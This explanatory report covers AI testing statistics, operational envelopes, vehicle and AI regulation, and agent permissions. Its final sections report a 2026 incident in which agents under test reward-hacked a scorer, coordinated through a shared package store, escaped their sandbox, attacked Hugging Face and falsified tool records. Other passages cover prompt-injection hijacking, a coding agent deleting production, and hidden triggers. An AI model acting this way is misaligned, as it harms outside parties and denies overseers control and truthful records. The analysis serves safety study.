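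Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so testing how often cars cause them takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if cars that cause few injuries also cause few deaths, and a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions yet have a rare, lethal fault.

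Chatbots accumulate use far faster than cars do. Suppose a chatbot's 5 million daily users each send ten messages, for a total of 50 million a day. If its developer tests 10,000 messages and finds no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which would still allow 15,000 dangerous answers a day.

The developer would need to run 150 million tests without a dangerous answer to show that the chatbot gives no more than one a day on average. Its users send that many messages in three days, so for the rarest failures, the public will almost always have sent more messages than the developer tested.

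By the same arithmetic, tests are more likely to catch ordinary errors. A wrong refund policy that appears in 1% of an airline chatbot's answers has about a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 300 tests. A single failure is enough to prove that a fault exists, so testing is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three is a best case, because real tests seldom meet its conditions.

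The test cases have to come from the same population as the cases in use. If the lender tests 10,000 applications and none is from a newcomer, the result puts no upper bound on the failure rate for newcomers. If 30 are from newcomers and the network handles them all correctly, the bound for newcomers is about 10%, whatever the overall result. A network can therefore meet a threshold set for the average applicant and still fail often for a small group.

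The tests also have to be independent. A developer might write 100 questions and have a language model paraphrase each one 100 times. If the chatbot treats every version of a question alike, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The correct bound usually lies between the two.

The test must also catch the failures that occur. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the dangerous ones, the bound on the failure rate doubles. The system must also behave in the test as it does in use, which is doubtful for a model that can detect that it is being tested.

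### Forecasting what the tests didn't show

A tester can get more out of a limited number of cases by concentrating on those most likely to fail. Suppose newcomers make up 5% of the lender's applicants. It tests 1,000 newcomers and 1,000 others, and finds 80 errors among the newcomers and 5 among the rest. The overall error rate is

0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.9%

A random sample of 2,000 applicants would have contained only about 100 newcomers, so the estimate for them would have been much rougher. The weakness of targeted sampling is that the lender must already suspect that newcomers are a problem.

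Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A chatbot draws its words at random, so each prompt has some probability of producing a given dangerous answer, even if the chatbot answers safely every time anyone tries that prompt. An ordinary test records a pass whether that probability is one in a million or one in a trillion, but the researchers' method uses the difference.

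Testers can calculate the probability of a specific answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the answer. For a broader kind of behaviour, they can estimate the probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt. They then use the riskiest prompts to estimate how high the largest probability would be in a much bigger set of prompts.

Their forecast rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If p_n is the probability for the riskiest prompt one would expect among n, the method amounts to assuming that

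−log p_n ≈ C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −log p_n by the same proportion.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast looks like this.

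| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 (forecast) |

Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answer. But the forecast is that a million prompts would include at least one that produces a dangerous answer about 0.3% of the times it is sent. A user who sent that prompt 240 times would have a roughly even chance of getting such an answer.

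Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included help with making dangerous chemicals and a model's attempts to gain power. If this holds up more widely, it's a considerable advance on the rule of three, which only gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures.

The method still assumes that test prompts resemble those of real users. This assumption fails when people deliberately search for a dangerous answer, because they seek out unusual prompts. The method also assumes that the trend among the riskiest test prompts continues beyond them. A hidden trigger breaks this assumption, because every prompt without the trigger may have a negligible probability of producing a dangerous answer while the one with it has a probability near 1, and the tester would see no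 sign of it in the trend.

Many commercial services don't let outside auditors look up the probability of an arbitrary answer. Auditors then have to estimate it by repeated sampling, which takes millions of attempts for a single prompt if the probability is one in a million. A right to see these probabilities would burden a developer much less than handing over the model's parameters, but none of the American laws in the table gives outsiders such a right.

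### Harms that are hard to count

The calculations so far all assume that someone has decided what counts as a failure and can recognise one. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, doubts that this assumption suits many of the harms AI causes. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that risk regulation works best for problems people can quantify, and that it can present policy choices as technical ones. She says it also tends to focus on fixing a technology so that companies can use it, rather than on whether they should use it at all, and that it seldom compensates the people it fails to protect.

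The draft European standard on risk management supports part of her argument. It covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and an annex discusses how to set criteria for acceptable interference with those rights. A company would therefore decide how much discrimination or intrusion is tolerable and record its decision in a risk file alongside the AUC. The lender can use statistics to find that its network approves 45% of men and 40% of women with similar finances, but not to determine whether that gap is acceptable.

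Some harms could also be counted in principle but don't appear in the records, such as the lender's wrongful refusals. To measure them, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its network rejects and accept some losses. Few lenders would do that unless a law required it.

This also supports mandatory testing. Without a duty to test, a company can avoid finding out about a harm, and the harm doesn't become easier to prove later. Kaminski values lawsuits for the feedback they provide, but they depend on people knowing that a system has wronged them, and a newcomer who gets a refusal letter may simply assume that the bank is cautious.

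The AI Act also addresses some of her objections in other ways. It bans certain uses, such as social scoring, whatever their error rate, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Compensation remains a weakness, since a wrongly refused applicant gains nothing from the network staying within its threshold.

Her criticism is a stronger argument against letting providers set their own thresholds than against testing. A public authority could decide which errors count and how many are acceptable, and leave the measurement to engineers. It could also require a minimum number of test cases for each group a system will serve. For the lender, 300 newcomers would have been enough, because its network made the same mistake with nearly all of them.

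## How does an operational envelope limit what can go wrong?

The lender could have let its network score only applicants with a domestic payment history and had staff handle everyone else, instead of testing more newcomers. This rule, a simple operational envelope, would have prevented the wrongful refusals even if nobody had noticed the misread zeros. The idea is most developed for self-driving vehicles, where engineers call the envelope the operational design domain (ODD).

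### Four steps for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle between its station and hospital. The operator starts by listing the conditions under which the shuttle may drive.

| Condition | Permitted | How the shuttle checks it | What it does near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | One mapped 4 km route | Satellite positioning and a map | Never leaves the route |
| Speed | Up to 25 km/h | Wheel sensors | Stops accelerating |
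| Rain | Up to 8 mm per hour | Rain sensor | Ends the trip at the next stop |
| Light | At least 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day | Light sensor and clock | Starts no trip in the last half hour before the light fades |

The operator then has to show that the shuttle drives competently in these conditions. The rain limit, for example, depends on how far ahead the shuttle can see and how quickly it can stop. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and a braking rate a, it needs a distance of

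d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 25 km/h (6.9 m/s), with a half-second delay and gentle braking of 2 m/s² on a wet road, the stopping distance d is about 15.5 metres. If the operator wants the shuttle to detect a pedestrian at twice that distance, its laser scanner needs a range of 31 metres. The rain limit is 8 mm per hour because tests showed that the scanner's range falls to 31 metres at that rate.

The shuttle must also detect when it is approaching a limit. If rain can intensify by 1 mm per hour every minute, and the shuttle needs up to two minutes to reach the next stop, it has to react when the sensor reads 6 mm per hour to stay within a limit of 8.

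The last step is to hand over control or fall back to a safer state. A car can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. The shuttle has no driver, so it has to fall back by itself, usually by ending the trip at the next stop. In a sudden downpour, it would have to pull over at once, so the fallback has to work in worse conditions than the envelope permits.

An envelope makes tests more informative because the test cases are closer to those the system will meet in use. The operator can drive the same 4 km hundreds of times before the first passenger boards. But if the operator divides each of the four conditions into five levels, there are 625 combinations, and 300 runs of each would take almost 13 years at 40 trips a day. The operator would have to rely on simulation for most combinations.

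Simple instruments can check every condition in the table. A condition such as "no roadworks" is harder to enforce, because the shuttle's camera network has to recognise roadworks. If the network misses them, the shuttle will drive on without detecting that it has left its envelope.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards.

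| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement, with 62 parties | 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the parties taking part | 13 countries in favour |
| Effect | A vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks | Each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law |

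Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the treaty's members six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object.

The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that countries that voted for the regulation should start a national process to adopt some or all of it, and that a country that can't do so gives its reasons in writing. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. American law requires vehicle standards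 to be specific and objective, and most of the UN rules are not.

An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, set the operational envelope for automated lane keeping. The copy hosted by MarkLines allows lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version also capped the speed at 60 km/h. The new rules instead let each manufacturer define its own envelope and then justify it. The manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

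Sidley's account of the draft and Gardner's summary of the adopted rules (*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026) describe what else a manufacturer has to provide.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | What it could reveal about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage risks from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with internal and independent audits | That nobody was responsible for checking the rain sensor |
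| Safety case | Argue from evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | That the evidence covers dry roads but the claim includes wet ones |
| Tests | Combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible | That simulated rain affects the scanner less than real rain |
| Data recording | Store safety-related data in a standard format and protect it against tampering | What the shuttle detected before a collision |
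| In-service monitoring | Investigate and report safety-relevant events after release | That the shuttle often brakes late at one crossing |

Authorities can demand demonstrations or extra tests, so they don't have to accept the manufacturer's evidence without checking it. But the rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

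The performance requirements are also in words rather than numbers. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The forum made late changes to the sections on fallback and data recording, so the adopted text may differ from the draft there.

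### As safe as a competent and careful driver

Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average crash rate, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Driving the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would only show that a fleet is as safe as the average.

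The standard could mean that a manufacturer's fleet must cause fewer injuries per mile than careful drivers do, or that its vehicles must respond at least as well as a careful driver would in each kind of situation. A fleet could easily meet the first requirement while making mistakes that no careful driver would make. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. This would leave much of the interpretation to the company being assessed.

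### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers must report critical and significant events to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Monitoring can reveal faults too rare to appear in tests, though some will be discovered when they hurt someone.

Near misses could provide an earlier warning because they are far more common than crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for the estimated time to collision. But the records come from human drivers, and a self-driving car might always keep a generous distance and still fail to recognise someone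 lying in the road.

What counts as a failure is still in dispute. The reporting rules gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* contains a proposal to delete that example. The reasoning is fair, since some collisions are unavoidable or another driver's fault. But if manufacturers decide which collisions count, they have an incentive to blame others for doubtful ones. Authorities would need the stored data to check those decisions.

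### What the UN rules leave open

Governments began listing gaps in Regulation No. 185 within months of the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An approval authority could therefore have to enforce a requirement without an agreed way to check whether it has been met.

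A fallback should bring the vehicle to a safer state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. A vehicle may need this after a collision, a fault or an exit from its envelope, or when a person fails to take over. Another British paper asks what the vehicle must record and report afterwards, and whether its automated driving should be switched off.

Handing control to a person is also a weak point, because someone who has been watching a film is poorly prepared to drive for the first few seconds. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the system to keep control until the handover is complete and to reduce its own steering and braking gradually. If the person isn't suitably engaged by the end of the handover period, the vehicle would have to carry out the fallback itself. The same group also wants any entertainment allowed only during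 automated driving to stop as soon as the handover begins.

Some newer vehicles use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer. Japan warns that the decisions of these end-to-end systems are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. It has proposed identifying the issues before considering whether these systems need their own requirements.

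The European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, as GlobalAutoRegs notes. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, a thousand vehicles with the same software can all reach the same limit at once. Stopping may be a sensible fallback for one car, but it blocks the streets when dozens do it together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out.

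The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers may have vehicles on the road under the current text well before then.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and then stopped. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its fallback after a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, at up to about 7 miles per hour.

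The car was on a street it was allowed to use, at a permitted time and speed, so a check of the outside conditions would have found nothing wrong. The fallback would also have been reasonable if the software's reading of the situation had been correct, since a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor bump can cause another crash. It caused serious harm because that reading was false. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been a collision and would not have driven on without investigating. Judged situation by situation, the car fell short of a competent and careful driver, however good Cruise's overall record was.

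Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It estimated that without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles has about a 39% chance of showing up in 5 million, and a fault ten times rarer has about a 5% chance, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

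The case also shows how much monitoring depends on honest reports. Cruise later admitted that a report it had filed with federal regulators left out the dragging. Under the UN rules, an authority could compare the company's account with data from the vehicle's recorder.

### The edges of what a model has learned

An operational envelope describes conditions outside the vehicle, such as rain and road type. A learned system's abilities depend on its training, so its limits may not match the envelope's. On a dry, bright morning, the shuttle might meet a carnival procession on its route. Its instruments would all show conditions within the envelope, but its network's training data might not have included a person on stilts.

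The lender's network had the same problem. If the lender had checked only that each input was within its permitted range, every newcomer would have passed, because 0 is a valid entry. To keep newcomers out, the lender would have had to think of adding a condition about where the 0 came from.

Underspecification makes the gap harder to see, because two networks can perform equally well throughout the tested envelope but differently on the procession. The same written envelope can therefore be adequate for one network and too wide for the other.

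Engineers can try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. A program might compare the network's internal values for each new scene with those recorded in training, and trigger the fallback when they differ too much. But a detector that checks one scene per second and wrongly raises the alarm for 1% of familiar scenes would stop the shuttle about every 100 seconds. If the operator makes it less sensitive, it will miss more unfamiliar scenes. The detector can also miss an unfamiliar scene if the network's internal values don't reflect what is unusual about it.

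The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to bring the two boundaries closer together. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define an ODD for the learned component, separately from the conditions in which the whole aircraft operates. This ODD covers the ranges and distributions of the component's inputs, and developers have to show that their training data represent it. Such a description would at least have shown the lender how rarely zeros occurred in the training data.

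### A simple controller that can take over

Aviation engineers also use run-time assurance, which doesn't require anyone to know where a model's competence ends. A learned controller normally flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's position and speed, and switches to a simple backup controller shortly before the backup could no longer prevent an accident. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, which is feasible because both are simple. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the standards body ASTM has published a standard practice for it, F3269.

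Suppose a neural network controls a drone that must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. The drone can't descend faster than 10 metres per second. The monitor and backup need up to half a second to react, and the backup can slow the descent by 5 m/s². In the worst case, the drone loses

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

before it stops descending. If the monitor switches to the backup at 45 metres, the drone stays above 30 metres whatever the network commands. The network could have learned a shortcut, or contain a hidden trigger, and the guarantee would still hold.

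The guarantee holds only if the altitude reading and braking figure are correct and nothing is taller than the monitor's map shows. It also covers only the property the monitor checks, so the drone could stay above 30 metres and still deliver parcels to the wrong address.

The method works well when engineers can state the danger in a few measurable quantities and a simple manoeuvre reliably avoids it. American F-16 fighters have a similar system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. This protects the aircraft if the pilot loses consciousness, and a similar monitor can protect against a faulty network. The method is harder to apply in city traffic, because the safe action after a collision depends on whether someone is under the car, and engineers can't verify the perception needed to detect that in a simple controller. Loan decisions have no physical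 measurement like altitude to monitor, but the lender could still have a fixed rule that sends any application without a payment history to its staff.

In November 2025, EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 proposed the agency's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. It favours starting with less critical uses, and distinguishes systems whose parameters stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. A monitor like the drone's appeals to both agencies' applicants because it lets them concentrate the most demanding verification on the simple parts.

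### Intended purpose and human oversight

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's envelope is a written description of its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider states this purpose in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. It must assess the system's risks and test it for that purpose, and must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Deployers have to follow the instructions. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

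The lender could state that its network is for "applicants with at least 12 months of domestic payment history". This limit would have protected newcomers if someone had enforced it. The shuttle measures rain continuously, but a written purpose doesn't stop software from processing an application that falls outside it, so the lender would have to turn the statement into an automatic check. A provider also has a commercial reason to describe the purpose broadly, because a narrow description excludes customers.

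Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

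In terms of the shuttle example, the Act makes a person responsible for both detecting the limit and providing the fallback. This works only if the person can see that something is wrong. A loan officer who sees only a newcomer's low score can't tell, but one who also sees in the file that the applicant had a foreign address until last spring might.

Officers may also struggle to stay attentive. If an officer reviews 200 refusals a day and two are wrong, an officer who always agrees with the network is right 99% of the time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded from the evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate. The lender could make its officers' task more realistic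 by sending them fewer cases, selecting those near or outside the limits of the training data.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but some proposed rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, rely on the same kind of envelope. In *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example to those where no civilians are present. It also called for people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

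Limits on area and duration reduce the number of situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a drone looks for military radar vehicles, and its network would mistake a certain kind of civilian lorry for one. If such lorries enter each square kilometre at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that the drone meets at least one in an area A during a time T is

1 − e^(−r·A·T)

With r = 0.02, a drone that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours will almost certainly meet one. If its commander limits it to 4 square kilometres and half an hour, the chance falls to about 4%, even if nobody knows about the lorry problem.

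A drone can enforce these limits with a clock and a positioning system, although an enemy may jam the positioning signal. A limit on target type is weaker because the drone relies on its network to recognise the permitted targets. An instruction to attack only radar vehicles doesn't protect a lorry that the network misclassifies as one. Restricting the drone to an area without civilian traffic would protect civilian lorries better.

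The US Department of Defense already requires something similar in its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. If they can't, they must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The directive lets the military set the limits on area and time, so the same rule could permit a half-hour search of one valley or a week-long search of a coastline.

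An international limit would need agreement on such details. Governments have discussed them for years in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group had a mandate to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging the group to finish that work, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so either country could block a binding agreement there.

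## Can an operational envelope be drawn around an AI agent?

An airline that wants an AI agent to handle refunds can define the agent's operational envelope by limiting what it is able to do. The limits would cover which tools the agent may use, which data it may see, how much it may spend, which of its actions staff can undo, and which need their approval. Physical conditions such as rain and daylight can't define this envelope, because the agent works with messages, bookings and payments, and no instrument measures whether a customer's request is unusual.

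The airline can enforce such a list because a language model only produces text. To pay a refund, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with a booking number and an amount, and an ordinary program carries it out only if the list allows it. This program does the same job as the monitor that kept the drone above 30 metres. Programmers can check the program line by line, and its limits apply whatever the model has learned.

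### An envelope for a refund agent

The airline's list might look like this.

| Permission | What the agent may do | What the program does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up a booking, look up the refund policy, request a refund, reply to the customer | Rejects every other request |
| Data | See the bookings of the customer who has logged in | Returns nothing about anyone else |
| Spending | Refund up to €200 per booking and €5,000 a day in total | Holds the refund for staff |
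| Reversibility | Refund only the card that paid, after a 24-hour delay | Lets staff cancel during the delay |
| Approval | Propose larger refunds | Pays only after an employee approves in a separate program that the agent can't use |

Suppose the agent requests a refund of x euros. If B is the amount already refunded on that booking and D is the total refunded that day, the program pays without approval only if

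B + x ≤ 200 and D + x ≤ 5,000

A limit of €200 per request would be much weaker, because the agent could pay out €600 in three requests. The daily limit also has to cover all copies of the agent combined. If the airline ran 20 copies with a limit of €5,000 each, it could lose €100,000 in a day.

These permissions stop some failures completely and leave others untouched.

| Failure | Result |
|---|---|
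| A customer uploads a letter with hidden instructions to pay €50,000 into another account | Stopped, because no tool pays into other accounts |
| The agent tries to look up another passenger's booking | Stopped |
| Customers share a phrase that always gets them a refund | Limited to €5,000 a day |
| The agent misreads the policy and refunds €100 to someone who isn't entitled to it | Allowed, unless staff notice within 24 hours |
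| The agent refuses a valid claim | Allowed |
| The agent tells a customer that a non-refundable ticket is refundable | Allowed |

The errors that remain can add up. If the agent pays 40 refunds a day, averaging €100, and five of those are wrong, the airline loses about €180,000 a year without the agent reaching a limit. Wrongful refusals are as hard to see here as they were in the lender's records, because no money moves.

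A real agent has made mistakes of both kinds. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A minimum price and a list of permitted products would have prevented most of this, but would not have improved Claude's judgement about which permitted products to stock.

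### Singapore's framework and American work on agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched what the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the first governance framework designed specifically for AI agents. It asks organisations to assess and bound the risks in advance, including by limiting an agent's access to tools and data. It also asks them to make people meaningfully accountable, partly by deciding which actions need a person's approval. Finally, it asks them to use technical controls and enable users to act responsibly.

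The framework is similar to the airline's list, but it is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignored the advice could therefore still face a claim from a customer. Singapore issued an updated version on 20 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

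American work has concentrated on security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comments on securing agents in early 2026 and began an initiative on agent standards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had earlier found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the content it reads. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

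An agent that works through a person's logged-in accounts has that person's permissions, which are usually far wider than the task requires. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight may also have given it access to their email. The refund agent is safer in this respect because it started with no permissions and the airline added each one.

### Where the AI Act fits agents badly

The EU has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover them. But the Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is for, and refunds don't appear in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. The airline's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, even though the agent can spend €5,000 a day.

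Agents with no fixed purpose are harder to classify. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible. A provider that advertises an office agent for "any task" would struggle to argue that it had excluded high-risk uses such as sorting CVs.

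Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's requirements fit poorly even for agents that count as high-risk. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, equity and local priorities, so often no single decision is correct. They consider robustness more promising. However, in a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that the Act treats robustness narrowly, as technical redundancy, and overlooks agents whose objectives shift gradually over a long task.

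They also point out that Article 14's stop button relies on the assumption that halting an agent leaves things in a safe state. In December 2025, according to their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Pressing stop after the deletion would not have helped. The Act also requires providers to guard against familiar attacks such as tampered training data, but its list omits instructions hidden in a web page.

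Responsibility is divided too. The company that develops a model can't foresee every tool others will connect to it, and the airline can't see how the model reacts to hidden instructions. The 2026 amendments to the Act help when a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give some technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system this way.

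Gardhouse and Oueslati want the harmonised standards to explain how accuracy, oversight and data management apply to agents, and the AI Office to give guidance on loss of control and on risks that arise between agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists four problems that the January 2026 drafts of the standards address only in part: cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency when several parties' agents act in sequence, and behaviour that drifts in use.

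The criticism of accuracy applies less to the refund agent, because most claims have a right answer under the airline's policy. Even when a task has no right answer, an auditor can check whether the agent stayed within its permissions. A standard that required providers to state these permissions and test whether agents stay within them would avoid much of the difficulty with housing assistance, though it wouldn't show whether the agent had allocated the housing well.

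### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left an operational envelope that the company had built for dangerous work while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program by a specified route and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was not supposed to reach the internet or other agents. It could install software from an internal package store that OpenAI ran.

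OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. The research model carried out most of the activity.

Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified route didn't work. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed that the package store was shared, so any agent could find what another had left there. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials exposed by users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that compromised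 parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

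Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject a flag they hadn't obtained by the intended route, so they looked for other people's ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face to learn more. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the false flags would have passed. This reward hacking had victims outside the test.

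Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They relied on AI to analyse most of the transcripts and couldn't question the research model. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

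### A permitted tool and a missing fallback

OpenAI had permitted the package store because many tasks need software. But agents can also leave messages in a shared store, and an envelope that lists tools by their intended purpose can overlook such uses. Giving each agent a separate, read-only copy would have removed that channel, but it would have required more storage and left some packages unavailable.

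The agents also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts contained a false record of what a tool had done. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they couldn't rule out others. An auditor can rely on a log of tool calls only if the agent can't alter the software that writes it.

OpenAI also had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. Staff took the store offline on 5 July after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. It detected the next suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

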